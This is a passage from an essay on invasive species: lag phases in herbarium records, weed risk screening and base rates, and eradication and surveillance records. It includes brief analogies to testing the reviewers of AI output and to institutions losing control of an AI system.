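The lower percentages also have problems. Many series contain only a few dozen specimens, so the method will miss some real lags, especially short ones. It can also show a "phantom" lag for a plant that has spread slowly from the start. N(t) corrects only for general collecting effort. If botanists start looking for a particular weed, its share of specimens will rise even if it has not spread.

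Larkin found that exotic plants made up a growing proportion of all specimens in both of the study's databases. If exotic plants as a group really were becoming more common, a weed that spread at their average pace would remain a constant share of exotic specimens, and the model could wrongly classify its steady growth as a lag.

### Two plants with doubtful lags

The European sea rocket, *Cakile maritima*, has one of the better records, with 603 Australian specimens. In the model, the lag ends in 1949, 52 years after the first specimen, and treating years without specimens as missing data shortens it by only a year. But during those 52 years, botanists collected the plant in Western Australia, South Australia and Victoria. Hyndman and colleagues conclude that it was already spreading rapidly along the south coast while the number of specimens stayed low.

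Some of that spread may have been separate arrivals. Cousens and colleagues found that the Western Australian plants look different from those in the east and probably did not give rise to them. In either case, the plant was gaining ground across a continent during its supposed quiet period. Mapping where the specimens came from would have revealed this sooner than counting them.

The record for Yorkshire fog (*Holcus lanatus*), a pasture grass, contains only 50 specimens from New Zealand's South Island. Aikio and colleagues estimated its lag at 91 years. The new model gives 92 years if years without specimens count as zeros, but no lag if they count as missing data. There are more than six decades without specimens, and nobody can tell whether the grass was rare in those years or botanists ignored it.

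Treating every empty year as missing creates the opposite error, because it can hide real lags. Suppose botanists find an average of 0.2 specimens a year during a lag and 2 a year afterwards, a tenfold rise. If an analyst throws out the empty years, the remaining years average about 1.1 during the lag and 2.3 afterwards, a twofold rise that is much harder to detect in a short record. The 12% and 25% in the table are therefore probably too low. The 28% and 40% may be too high, because some of the zeros behind them come from years when nobody looked in the right places.

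Anyone who keeps records today can avoid this problem by writing down each search, including those that found nothing. Early plant collectors seldom did.

### Nine regions compared

*Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* applies the yearly-count model to far more plants. Robeck and colleagues began with 12,538 series from Australia, the two main islands of New Zealand, Madagascar, South Africa, Japan, Great Britain, Ireland and the United States. Removing those with too few usable records left 5,711, covering 3,505 species. They found lags in 1,998 of these series, or 35%. The share ranged from 24% on New Zealand's North Island to 40% in the United States. Lags lasted about 40 years on average.

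This is the best available estimate of how common lags are among naturalised plants, meaning those that maintain wild populations. But the other 65% did not all spread promptly, because the method also classifies a plant as having no lag if its share of specimens never rises. *Effective ecology*, a post about the study, acknowledges that some of these plants may still be dormant. The estimate also excludes plants with fewer than 15 records, and a plant in the middle of a lag is especially likely to have few. So 35% isn't the chance that a plant that isn't spreading today will spread later.

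The longest lags are especially doubtful. The longest of all is 320 years, for sycamore maple in Britain, which botanists first recorded in 1613. That lag would have ended around 1933, but there are too few specimens from the 17th century to show how the tree was spreading then. In Australia, the longest lag is 221 years, for serrated tussock, a South American grass first recorded there in 1770, 18 years before the first British settlement. An error in the date or place seems more likely than a wild population, and without that record the lag would be far shorter.

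Robeck and colleagues also looked at 1,292 species that had naturalised in more than one region. Of these, 12% had a lag in every region, 30% had no lag in any region, and 58% had a lag in some regions but not others. They infer that, for most species, whether a lag occurs depends more on the region than on the plant. They add that plants without lags behave more consistently, so it may be easier to predict which species will never have one.

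Chance alone would produce a similar pattern. If every series had an independent 35% chance of showing a lag, a species in two regions would give mixed results 46% of the time, and a species in three regions 68% of the time. The species in this comparison appeared in between two and three regions on average, so 58% is about what one would expect. Lags would also be absent everywhere more often than present everywhere, because they are the less common outcome. The figures do show that a lag in one country is a poor guide to the next, but not whether this is because of differences between regions, luck, or errors in detecting lags.

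To find out what ends a lag, Robeck and colleagues compared the climates in which botanists had collected each plant during and after its lag. They used 553 cases with at least 15 specimens from each phase and described the climate at each site with eight measures of temperature and rainfall. They then plotted the specimens from each phase as a cloud of points. In 81% of cases, the centre of the cloud moved further between phases than it did when they shuffled the specimens at random. On average, 44% of the later specimens came from climates outside the plant's range during the lag. The climates differed by at least one of these two tests in 98% of cases.

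The shift fits the explanation that a lag ends when a plant reaches better habitat, but any plant that spreads will meet new climates, whether or not those climates helped it spread. Robeck and colleagues therefore took 1,849 plants without a lag, divided each record into an earlier and a later part, and measured the same distance. The distance was significantly smaller than for the plants with lags, so ordinary spread does not seem to explain the whole shift.

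The number of specimens might explain some of the rest. Plants with more specimens collected during the lag showed smaller shifts in climate. Robeck and colleagues acknowledge that plants with larger early populations may really have shifted less, but also that a handful of specimens may give a poor picture of where a plant was growing. They used average climate for 1950 to 2000 throughout, which kept climate change from confusing the comparison but meant that they could not test whether warming had ended any of the lags. They conclude only that finding a new climate "may play a role".

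### Known planting dates and bird counts

Studies with known arrival dates avoid some of these difficulties. Starting in 1919, the botanist Harold Lyon planted hundreds of introduced species in Hawaii's Manoa Valley to see which could reforest damaged land. Lyon and a colleague searched the valley for escaped seedlings and reported on them every year until 1950, and later staff also kept notes. Daehler (2009), in *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants*, used these records to study 23 of the species that later became pests. The woody plants took an average of 14 years from planting to first recorded escape, with a range of 2 to 22. The two herbaceous plants took 4 and 6 years. Although the records cover 89 years, none of the 23 species began to spread more than 22 years after planting.

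Earlier research had estimated average lags in Europe of 170 years for trees and 131 for shrubs by comparing the dates when plants appeared on planting lists with the dates when they appeared in published lists of wild plants. The lists of wild plants could be decades out of date. Daehler also points out that tropical plants can grow all year, and that Lyon planted them close to semi-natural vegetation, whereas a tree in a city garden may have nowhere suitable to spread.

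Even Lyon's records show signs of uneven searching. Eleven of the 23 first escapes were recorded from 1937 to 1939, although the planting dates range from 1920 to 1935. Those may have been good years for seedlings, or the searchers may have looked harder. Daehler concludes that every species began to spread within a few years of maturing, but some entries don't fit this well. For example, the shrub *Ardisia elliptica* matures in two or three years, but its first escape was recorded 18 years after planting.

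Daehler also measured a different lag, from planting to the first wild seedlings, whereas the herbarium studies measured from the first specimen to a rise in the rate of collection. A plant could escape after ten years and then remain scarce for another fifty. The Hawaiian evidence therefore shows that plants can escape quickly from a favourable site, but it does not rule out a lag afterwards.

An experiment on insects comes closer to testing for a change in growth rate. Daehler describes how Memmott and colleagues released insects in groups of different sizes and monitored them over time. The smaller groups took longer to reach any given size, but this was only an apparent lag, because all the groups grew exponentially.

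Birds may differ from plants. Aagaard and Lockwood found lags in most of the 17 introduced bird species they studied in Hawaii. They used yearly counts by volunteers instead of specimens, which is an advantage because a count of zero means that people looked and found none. The lags averaged about 16 years, and the populations peaked only about eight years after the lag ended, which would leave managers little time to respond. However, Hyndman and colleagues criticise the statistics because the method did not account for how random variation behaves in counts and allowed only two phases of growth. Seventeen species on one group of islands are also too few to conclude that lags are more common in birds than in plants.

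### Lags in recent reviews

In their review *The impacts of biological invasions*, Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2025) say that the impacts of introduced species remain uncertain partly because of long delays before effects become apparent. The simplified spread curve in a companion review, *The spread of non‐native species*, begins with a lag.

Ecologists still infer lags from the shape of a curve. *Projecting global shifts in the invasive potential of Bidens pilosa L*, a 2025 study of a widespread weed, describes a gradual increase in records over 25 years and a massive one after about 75. It attributes the slow start to a lag phase linked to adaptation and environmental change. Steady exponential growth or a rise in the number of botanists recording the plant would produce a curve of the same general shape.

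Robeck and colleagues say that lags are less common than the invasion literature often suggests. For naturalised plants, a better working estimate is that about one in three species has a lag, rather than three in four.

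## Trait studies and screening tools for predicting invaders

Collection records can reveal a lag only after it has ended. Officials deciding whether to let in a new plant need an answer before the country has any records of it. They can still find out how many individuals are likely to arrive, whether the climate suits the species, whether it has invaded anywhere else, and how it grows and breeds. This information helps predict whether a species will establish, but it is much less useful for predicting whether an established species will spread, which is what anyone monitoring a lag phase wants to know.

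### Numbers, climate and past invasions

Ecologists have measured the effect of propagule pressure, the number of individuals released, more thoroughly than that of any other predictor. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies and found an average effect size of 0.47 (95% credible interval 0.34 to 0.59), equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44 between propagule pressure and establishment success. The relationship was weaker in plants than in animals. It was also weaker in analyses that included other predictors, perhaps because propagule pressure is partly a proxy for them.

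In the eleven studies that were experiments with usable raw data, releasing ten times as many individuals multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11. For example, if ten insects had a 20% chance of founding a population, a hundred would have a chance of about 74%. The number released made the most difference between 10 and 100, so Cassey and colleagues advise keeping releases below ten individuals, and warn that even this does not remove the risk.

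Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, dispute the general rule that larger releases are more likely to establish. In 227 releases of two to ten birds, they found no relationship between the number released and success. Of 67 pairs, 18 established (27%), as did 4 of 17 groups of ten (24%). A reply, *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, analysed individual releases with logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and found a strong positive relationship. Both results could be right if numbers matter a lot above ten birds and very little below. In that case, small releases are less safe than the general rule suggests, since 28% of those in Moulton and Cropper's sample succeeded.

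In 49 studies of birds, fish, insects, mammals, plants, reptiles and amphibians, and shellfish, ecologists tested 115 characteristics. Only three were associated with establishment in at least four independent data sets and had no contrary results: the number released, a good climate match, and a history of invading elsewhere. Only climate match was consistently associated across groups with the size of the range a species later occupied, and no single group had two independent data sets to support this.

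A history of invasion is useful because it reflects everything that helped the species succeed, including causes that nobody has identified. But a species that people have never moved has no such history, and neither does a newly released AI system. A clean record can also mislead, because a plant that looks harmless abroad may still be in a lag phase there.

### Biological traits

In the 1960s, the botanist Herbert Baker tried to list the traits of an "ideal weed". Pearson reports that ecologists have largely abandoned the idea, because no trait or set of traits explains invasiveness everywhere. Invasiveness here means a species' tendency to spread widely once established outside its native range.

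Across 117 comparative studies, invasive plants on average grew faster and larger than other plants and did better on measures of reproduction and survival. *Similarity of introduced plant species to native ones facilitates naturalization* reports that invasive plants were on average 1.2 metres taller than native ones. Their seeds were heavier only in forests, and their leaf area per gram did not differ.

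However, 111 of those 117 studies compared invaders with native plants. An import official needs to know how invaders differ from introduced plants that stay harmless, and only six studies made that comparison. They found clear differences in size and in reproduction and survival, but not in growth rate or the other traits. So few studies could easily have missed other real differences.

The traits that matter often differ between groups of animals. Cuthbert, Bodey and colleagues, in *Harnessing traits to predict economic impacts from biological invasions*, report that the cost of an invasion is linked to lifespan and breadth of habitat in birds, to fecundity and diet in mammals, and to age at maturity and diet in reptiles. They also point out that a list of a species' traits ignores differences between its populations, and that these populations can have very different effects in different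 places.

A trait can help a species at one stage of invasion and hinder it at another. *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2006) found that people were much more likely to introduce game species than animals that nobody hunts, but that game species tended to be less likely to establish and spread. The meta-analysis *The General Trends of Genetic Diversity Change in Alien Plants’ Invasion* found that genetic diversity did not substantially influence plants' success. Traits have been no better at predicting lags. Kelly and colleagues found that gestation period did not explain which introduced herds had grown slowly.

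### How Australia scores a plant

People brought in about two thirds of Australia's naturalised plants for gardens or farms, according to Lonsdale (2010) in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*. The government can therefore assess many potential weeds before they arrive. The Department of Agriculture's *Development of the Weed Risk Assessment system* describes how Australia once checked imports against a list of prohibited plants. After a review in 1996, it switched to a list of permitted plants. Importers may now bring in seeds of a new species only if the species has passed the Weed Risk Assessment and is on the permitted list.

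The assessment has up to 49 questions about where the plant grows and has become a weed, its undesirable traits, and its biology. As the Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system* explains, most answers add or subtract a point and an unknown counts as zero, though a few questions carry different weights. The total leads to one of three decisions:

- **Below 1:** Australia accepts the plant.
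- **From 1 to 6:** Australia keeps the plant out until assessors have evaluated it further.
- **Above 6:** Australia rejects the plant.

Suppose a garden shrub gains a point on fifteen questions, loses a point on six, and has unknown answers to the rest. Its score is 9, so it is kept out. Assessors have to answer a minimum number of questions before the score counts. Otherwise, a plant nobody knew anything about would score zero and be let in.

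The developers tested the system on 370 species already in Australia. It accepted none of the 139 serious weeds and rejected only 7% of the 84 species that were not weeds, while 29% of all the species needed further evaluation. These results overstate the system's accuracy, because the developers used the same 370 species to choose the thresholds.

*Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) compared later tests of the system in New Zealand, Hawaii, other Pacific islands, the Czech Republic, Japan's Bonin Islands and Florida. On average, the system correctly identified 90% of major invaders and 70% of non-invaders. Four of the tests added a second set of questions for undecided cases, which reduced their number by more than 60% on average.

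A test on pines suggests that this accuracy depends on knowing whether a species has naturalised elsewhere. *How robust is the Australian Weed Risk Assessment protocol?* (2012) scored 115 pine species for New Zealand and Great Britain. The scores helped to predict which species had naturalised only when they included that information. They did not predict how far naturalised pines had spread, which is the stage where a lag would occur. Pines are closely related, however, so they are harder to tell apart than a more varied set of plants.

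### What hindsight tests cannot show

Lonsdale compares these tests with trials of medical screening and finds them much less rigorous. In a good medical trial, the person who reads the scan doesn't know which patients are ill. Weed assessors often do know which plants are weeds, and this could influence their answers to questions that call for judgement. Testers also drop species they can't find enough information about, and these may be the ones officials most need help with.

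A screening score may depend on information that nobody had before the plant arrived. Plants often grow differently in a new country, where they have escaped the pests and diseases of their native range, so an assessor who describes a weed's vigour from plants growing in Australia is using later evidence. Similarly, a plant that reached Florida in 1920 may have become a weed in six other countries since then, but an official in 1920 could not have known that.

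Lags make even the known outcomes uncertain, because a plant that testers classify as harmless may start to spread fifty years later. The test will then have counted a correct prediction as a false alarm if the system rejected the plant, or a mistake as a success if the system accepted it. Nobody can tell from the test how often either has happened.

Finally, the mix of species in a test often differs from the mix that people want to import. Weeds made up 77% of the 370 species in the original trial. *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system* reports that this share varies between later tests, as does the amount of evidence that testers required. Depending on the share of weeds in a group, the same system can be right about nearly all the plants it rejects or wrong about nearly all of them.

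### The tens rule

The base rate is the share of all species that turn out harmful, before anyone applies a test. A common starting point is the *tens rule*, which Pearson traces to work by Williamson and Fitter in 1996. Under this rule, about 10% of arriving species survive in the wild, about 10% of those form self-sustaining populations, and about 10% of those become pests, so about one in 1,000 arriving species would become a pest.

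The rule fits some groups badly. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke 2008) found that mammals and birds succeed far more often than the rule predicts. Pearson cites an earlier estimate that about 50% of vertebrates pass each step. At that rate, one arrival in eight would become a pest after three steps.

Some of this difference may come from poor records, since people are more likely to notice an introduction that succeeds than one that fails. *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders* (Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues, 2012) examined 206 successful and 165 failed amphibian introductions, a success rate of 56%. The number of unrecorded failures is unknown, but if people had recorded every success and only one failure in ten, the true rate would be 11%, close to the 10% that the tens rule predicts.

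The original estimate for plants came from small groups of species in Great Britain and Australia. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) assembled a database of 9,501 established plants and 2,924 invasive ones, and found that the percentage of established species that do harm varies greatly around the world. An official therefore needs an estimate for the relevant region and type of plant, and even that will be too low if some established species are still in a lag phase.

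### Why most flagged species are harmless

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 species proposed for import would be harmful, a base rate of 2%, and that a test flags 90% of the harmful species and 15% of the rest. It would flag 18 harmful species and 147 harmless ones, so only about 11% of the flagged species would be harmful.

The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Harmful species per 1,000 | Species flagged | Harmful species among them | Chance that a flagged species is harmful |
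|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | About 1 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 165 | 18 | 11% |
| 100 | 225 | 90 | 40% |
| 500 | 525 | 450 | 86% |
| 770, as in the original Australian trial | 728 | 693 | 95% |

The 15% in this example is more favorable than the Australian system's record. Gordon and colleagues found that the system correctly identified 70% of non-invaders. If it kept out the other 30%, it would stop 294 harmless species and the 18 harmful ones, so only 6% of the species it stopped would be harmful.

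Ecologists have long disagreed about whether invasions can be predicted. Some have called it futile, while others have reported screening systems with impressive accuracy. Lonsdale uses the base rate to explain how both can be right. When harmful species are rare, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a test's value. If 2% of plants were weeds, an official who accepted every plant would be right 98% of the time but would let in every weed.

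We can be more confident about the species that pass the test. In the example, only two of the 835 species that pass are harmful, so a species that passes has about a 0.24% chance of being harmful, down from 2% before the test. This assumes that the test catches 90% of harmful species, including those with a long lag.

### When false alarms are worth the cost

Defenders of screening reply that a false alarm may cost very little. A nursery that can't import one shrub can usually sell another, whereas a bad weed can cost farmers money every year. In the example, screening keeps out 18 harmful species and 147 harmless ones. Screening is better than letting everything in if a harmful species costs more than about 8 times (147 divided by 18) what a harmless one is worth.

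A total ban would also stop the last two harmful species, but it would exclude another 833 harmless ones. The ban is better than screening only if a harmful species costs more than about 417 times what a harmless one is worth. Screening is therefore the best of the three policies across a wide range of costs, if the screening itself is cheap.

Economic studies of Australia support this argument. The Department of Agriculture cites an analysis by Keller, Lodge and Finnoff, which found that the system produced net benefits within a decade. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* cites savings of up to 1.8 billion Australian dollars over 50 years.

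Hulme (2012), in *Weed risk assessment*, argues that screening systems are usually too inaccurate for such low base rates, even after allowing for costs and benefits. In the example, if only one species in 1,000 is harmful, screening pays only when a harmful species costs over 160 times what a harmless one is worth. Hulme also suspects that even an improved system might do no better than a simple check of a plant's invasion history and climate match, which fits the results for pines.

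This is a good argument against long questionnaires but a weaker one against screening, because a two-question check is still a screen. The economic case seems strong for ornamental plants with many substitutes, but less clear for a valuable crop or for a type of organism whose base rate nobody knows.

Hulme would put more effort into finding and managing weeds after they arrive, partly because many have a lag long enough for people to detect them early. That would help with plants already in the country, which border screening cannot stop. But Robeck and colleagues found a lag in only about a third of the plant records they assessed, so managers can't assume that a weed will have one.

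### Estimating a lag before a pest arrives

Regulators sometimes have to estimate a lag for a species that has not yet established. The eggplant fruit and shoot borer, *Leucinodes orbonalis*, is a small moth from southern Asia whose larvae sometimes reach the European Union in imported fruit. Bragard, Baptista and colleagues (2024) used models and expert judgement to assess it for the European Food Safety Authority in *Pest risk assessment of Leucinodes orbonalis for the European Union*.

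They gave a separate range for each step. Their median estimate for establishment was 0.00014 new populations a year, or about one every 7,000 years. Even the upper end of their 90% range implied a wait of about 380 years. If the moth established itself, they expected a lag with a median of 34.5 years and a 90% range of about 5 to 92 years. It would then spread at about 2.3 kilometres a year, with a range of 0.65 to 7.

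The lag in this estimate is the time the population needs to grow before it spreads at a steady rate. Part or all of it could therefore be an apparent lag caused by ordinary exponential growth.

The range allows very different outcomes. Forty years after establishment, a population with the median lag would have spread about 13 kilometres at the median speed. With a five-year lag it would have spread about 80 kilometres, and with a 92-year lag it would not have started spreading. Without targeted control, the moth might eventually destroy about 4.5% of the eggplant crop, but growers could not tell from the lag estimate whether that would happen in their lifetimes.

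Bragard and colleagues did not calculate how well different precautions would work, because the moth was so unlikely to establish. If it did establish, inspectors could use the estimate to judge how long they might have to keep looking. After thirty years without visible spread, there would still be a more than 50% chance that the lag had not ended.

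## Field records of surveillance and eradication

Screening lets some harmful species through, so governments also search for new arrivals and try to remove them. This often works if the infestation is small and the species is easy to find. It works much less often when a species hides well or when an agency stops checking the places it has treated.

### Success rates by infested area

Some of the most cited figures come from Rejmánek and Pitcairn's study of one agency's attempts in California, over 28 years, to eradicate 18 weed species from 53 places. The agency almost always succeeded when it had to search no more than about a hectare. According to EPPO, a plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, about 30% of attempts succeeded on areas of 1 to 100 hectares, and about 25% on areas of 100 to 1,000 hectares. The drop in success after the first hectare is probably not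 due to chance, but with so few infestations, the difference between 30% and 25% easily could be.

Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, tested four common explanations for success on 136 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. About half of the campaigns had succeeded. Local campaigns succeeded more often than regional or national ones, although 32% of national campaigns worked. The other three explanations, a fast reaction, good preparation and an island location, had no detectable effect.

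In *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012), the team enlarged the collection to 173 campaigns and analysed it with classification trees, which repeatedly split the cases by whichever factor best separates successes from failures. Campaigns against infestations smaller than 4,905 hectares succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 33% for larger ones. This time speed also seemed to matter. Campaigns were likely to succeed if officials started within about four years. In the larger infestations, the success rate was 47% when they started within 11 months and 15% when they started later.

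These thresholds are rough, because the infested area was unknown for 73 of the 173 campaigns and the software set the thresholds to fit the known outcomes. In cross-validation, which tests a model on cases not used to build it, this tree classified about two thirds of campaigns correctly, compared with half for guessing.

Reaction time was also measured inconsistently, from the pest's arrival if officials knew when that was and from its discovery if they didn't. Suppose a beetle arrives in 1990, somebody notices it in 2000, and a campaign starts in 2001. The delay is eleven years by the first measure and one year by the second. In the first analysis, 74% of the campaigns started within a year, which left few slow ones for comparison. The evidence that infested area matters is better than the evidence that speed does, and speed probably matters mainly because infestations grow while officials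 wait.

Even the effect of area may be partly misleading. Some small populations would have died out without a campaign, for example because of an Allee effect, but are counted as successful eradications.

### Insects that are easy to trap

Tobin, Kean and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs*, compiled 672 programmes against insects and other arthropods in 91 countries. Of these, 395 succeeded, 110 failed, and 167 were unfinished or had an unknown outcome. Eradication was harder over larger areas here too, but the effect was smaller than for Californian weeds. Each tenfold increase in area divided the odds of success by 1.3. A programme with an 85% chance of success over one square kilometre would have a chance of about 66% over 10,000.

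Ease of detection made a much bigger difference. The odds of success were about eight times higher for species that are easy to detect, usually with a trap baited with the insect's own scent. Programmes against flies and moths succeeded about 87% and 86% of the time, compared with 59% for beetles. Insects that feed inside wood were the hardest to eradicate.

Programmes that first found the insect in a targeted trap also did better than those that found it by searching likely sites. However, this difference disappeared when Tobin and colleagues left out the gypsy moth and the medfly, which accounted for almost a fifth of the programmes. Programmes against easily detected species still did better after this exclusion.

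Costs were available for only 141 programmes. On average, a programme covering ten times the area cost about 2.6 times as much. One covering a square kilometre would cost roughly $0.6 million in 2005 dollars, and one covering 10,000 square kilometres would cost roughly $26 million. Failed programmes cost about as much as successful ones of the same size. An agency that waits until an infestation has spread therefore pays more and is less likely to succeed.

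### Failures that nobody recorded

Of the arthropod programmes with a known outcome, 78% succeeded, but agencies are more likely to publicise a success than a failure. If they had reported every success and only one failure in three, the true rate would be about 54%. Pluess and colleagues counted campaigns still running at the end of 2009 as failures, which biases their studies in the other direction.

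*Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* (Howell, 2012) covers all 111 weed eradication programmes that New Zealand's Department of Conservation began between 1998 and 2004, so it includes failures as well as successes. By 2008, four programmes had cleared every known site. All four had started with less than a hectare of weeds, but many programmes of similar size had not succeeded.

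Four successes in 111 programmes is too low an estimate of the final success rate, because 86 programmes were still running and success required a weed to disappear from a whole administrative area. But even among the 25 programmes that had either cleared every site or given up, the success rate was only 16%. This is far below the rates in the international collections, and unrecorded failures may explain part of the gap.

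Howell also reports that in 15 of the 21 programmes that the department abandoned, staff had underestimated how far the weed had already spread. Staff in Whangarei, for example, found 131 new sites of butterflybush in four years. In 39% of the continuing programmes, staff visited fewer than three quarters of the known sites in an average year. EPPO's *Elimination of plants at the site scale*, which summarises a study by Dodd and colleagues, lists the rate of monitoring among the factors that affect whether a weed disappears from a site.

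The best predictor of progress in New Zealand was which local office ran the programme. Programmes had cleared an average of 66% of their sites in the most successful group of offices and less than 1% in the least successful group. Howell could only speculate about the reasons, and the differences were not highly significant in further tests. The initial size of the infestation had no detectable effect on progress, unlike in the international studies. Howell suspects that the department started too many programmes.

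Eradication on islands has a much better record. *Species eradication for ecosystem restoration* reports success on about 88% of roughly 1,000 islands. Rats, the most common target, leave no seeds in the soil, and the sea limits where people have to search and how easily the animals can return.

### How many searches are enough

Officials declare a species eradicated after searches find nothing. Tobin and colleagues generally required two to three generations without a find before counting an eradication as successful. That may be too short for an insect that survives in small numbers, as the medfly seems to have done in California, so some species recorded as eradicated may still have been present.

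To judge an empty search, officials need to know its detection probability, the chance that it finds something that is present. Suppose that each visit to a site has a 10% chance of finding a plant that is growing there. The chance of missing the plant on every one of n visits is

(1 − 0.1)ⁿ = 0.9ⁿ

If a surveyor has a 10% chance of finding a plant on each visit, the chance of missing it every time is 35% after ten visits and 4.7% after 29. The surveyor therefore needs 29 visits without a find to be 95% confident that they would have found the plant if it were there. With a 50% chance per visit, five visits would be enough, and with a 1% chance, it would take 299.

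The chance that the plant is present after 29 empty visits also depends on how likely it was to be there at the start. If that starting chance was 50%, the visits reduce it to about 4.5%. If officials were 90% sure the plant was there, perhaps because it grew there last year, the chance is still 30%.

The calculation assumes that visits are independent, meaning that missing the plant once does not make the surveyor more likely to miss it next time. Real visits often break this assumption because people walk the same path, come in the same season or misidentify the plant in the same way.

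Suppose half of all such plants grow beside a path, where each visit has a 20% chance of finding them, and the other half grow behind a fence that the surveyor never crosses. The average chance per visit is still 10%. After 29 visits, the surveyor would almost certainly have found a plant beside the path but could not have found one behind the fence, so the overall chance of missing a plant is 50%, ten times what the formula gives. Even if the chances of finding a plant on each visit were 18% beside the path and 2% behind the fence, the overall chance of missing it would be 28%.

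Repeating the same kind of visit does little to find plants that earlier visits missed. The surveyor has to search fenced-off land, return in another season or send someone who uses a different method. Agencies can also measure detection probability by hiding a known number of plants and counting how many the searchers find, much as an office could insert errors into an AI system's output to test its reviewers.

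### Searching Lake Mendota and Chicago's waterways

The spiny water flea in Lake Mendota, the Wisconsin lake described earlier, shows how low the probability of detection can be. As many as 200 rounds of sampling missed it. If the rounds were independent, each probably had less than about a 1.5% chance of detecting it, since with a higher chance, 200 rounds would have had at least a 95% chance of finding it. Undergraduates on a class trip noticed the outbreak in September 2009, when their net brought up hundreds of water fleas.

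The water flea was hard to detect partly because it was rare. Spear and colleagues report that the lake also seemed unsuitable for the species, because it is warm and rich in nutrients, while water fleas prefer cold lakes with fewer nutrients. Two individuals later turned up in stored samples, so people had caught the animal before 2009 without recognising it. Re-examining old samples could have revealed the invader years earlier.

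Spear and colleagues argue that sleeper populations like this one may be common. Species, even highly invasive aquatic ones, are scarce in most places where they live. The chance of detecting a population also falls exponentially as its numbers shrink, so maps of known invaders probably omit many small populations. Nobody knows how many of these would ever break out.

Surveyors can sometimes find scarce animals by looking for environmental DNA, the genetic material that organisms shed into water, soil or air. Near Chicago, a DNA survey detected Asian carp with less than one person-day of work. Electrofishing, which stuns fish with an electric current for collection, took 93 person-days to detect them.

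However, electrofishing catches the fish itself, while a water sample shows only that carp DNA was present. The DNA might have drifted from elsewhere or come from a dead fish. As an early warning, a positive DNA sample is therefore a good reason to search a place more closely, but weaker grounds for an expensive removal campaign.

| Method | What it detects | What it can miss or leave uncertain |
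|---|---|---|
| Netting or electrofishing | Animals at a known place and time | Scarce animals, and species the crew does not recognise |
| Environmental DNA | Genetic traces of a species | Whether the animals are alive, how many there are and whether they breed there |
| Lake sediment | Past presence of species with durable remains | The exact year of arrival, and species that leave no recognisable remains |
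| Baited traps | Insects that respond to the bait | Other species, and insects outside the trap's range |
| Reports from the public | Conspicuous species in places people visit | Small, hidden or unfamiliar species |

Even catching an animal may not show whether its species is established. In 2017, somebody found a single bloody red shrimp in Duluth-Superior harbour, the first known from Lake Superior. It could have been a stray or a member of an established population.

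Early detection also helps only if managers can act on it. They could hardly have prevented the cold summer that seems to have triggered the outbreak in Lake Mendota. But Spear and colleagues note that managers control some other possible triggers, such as water levels and fires, and could manage these to keep a known sleeper population small.

### The same seaweed in California and Monaco

In June 2000, divers monitoring eelgrass in a lagoon north of San Diego found *Caulerpa taxifolia*, a tropical seaweed that had already spread across parts of the Mediterranean seabed. In the lagoon, it covered only about 0.13 hectares, but in patches scattered across 42 hectares. A second infestation turned up in ponds connected to a harbour further north.

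Treatment began 17 days after the discovery. Divers covered the patches with tarpaulins and put chlorine underneath, then kept searching for years. Officials declared the seaweed eradicated in 2006, after spending more than $7 million. Success was far from certain, since Californian agencies had eradicated only about 30% of land weeds covering a similar area.

The people involved had authority, money and much of the response already in place. The regional water board treated the discovery like an oil spill, which released emergency funds. A team of divers was already working in the lagoon. The federal government had listed the Mediterranean strain as a noxious weed the year before, so officials didn't first have to argue about whether it was harmful.

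Monaco had an even better opportunity to remove the same seaweed in 1984, when people found about one square metre of it below the Oceanographic Museum, which had kept it in its aquariums. Divers could probably have removed it by hand in a day, but nobody with the authority to order this did. By 1989 it covered about a hectare. Scientists and officials then argued for years about where it had come from and how much harm it would do, and by the end of 2000 the seaweed had affected about 130 square kilometres of seabed in six countries.

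The comparison is a little unfair to Monaco. Californian officials acted quickly partly because they had seen what happened in the Mediterranean, while people in Monaco in 1984 had no such example. The first institutions to lose control of an AI system could be in Monaco's position, able to see the system's growing role but without evidence from an earlier case that it mattered.

California's success does not necessarily contradict the finding by Pluess and colleagues that preparation made no detectable difference. They measured preparation by the documents that existed when the pest appeared, such as risk analyses and contingency plans, so their measure would have missed California's divers and emergency funds. They suggest that what matters may be how fully people carry out a plan, which nobody had measured.

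### Dividing money between searching and removal

An agency with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on looking for infestations and how much to keep for removing them. Pluess and colleagues cite models of this choice for orange hawkweed and zebra mussels. A simple version of the reasoning is that another search is worthwhile if

q × p × S > c

- **q** is the current chance that the species is present.
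- **p** is the chance that one search finds it if it is.
- **S** is the money saved by finding it now instead of later.
- **c** is the cost of the search.

Suppose that a search costs $500 and has a 10% chance of finding a plant that is present, and that an early find saves $200,000. Searching is worthwhile as long as the chance that the plant is there is above 2.5%, so a site that starts at 2% isn't worth searching. If the chance starts at 10%, it falls below 2.5% after 14 empty searches, and the agency should spend its money elsewhere. If the plant were there, 14 searches would have had a 77% chance of finding it.

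So 95% confidence is not always the right target. By the same calculation, a weed that would do ten times as much avoidable damage is worth 36 searches, more than the 29 needed for 95% confidence. When discovering a problem late would mean severe or irreversible damage, it makes sense to keep looking even if the chance of finding anything is small.

Finding an infestation yields the saving S only if someone acts on it, and an agency that spends its whole budget on searching may not be able to afford removal. Agencies also need to keep searching during removal, because the New Zealand programmes often failed when staff had not found the edges of the infestation.

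Planners have little evidence for estimating these numbers. Pluess and colleagues found costs for only 35% of their 136 campaigns and staffing for only 15%. In their larger study, they asked people how well the parties had coordinated, and 120 of 148 replies described the coordination as "well functioning". These answers did not help explain why about half of the campaigns failed.

### Dark invasions

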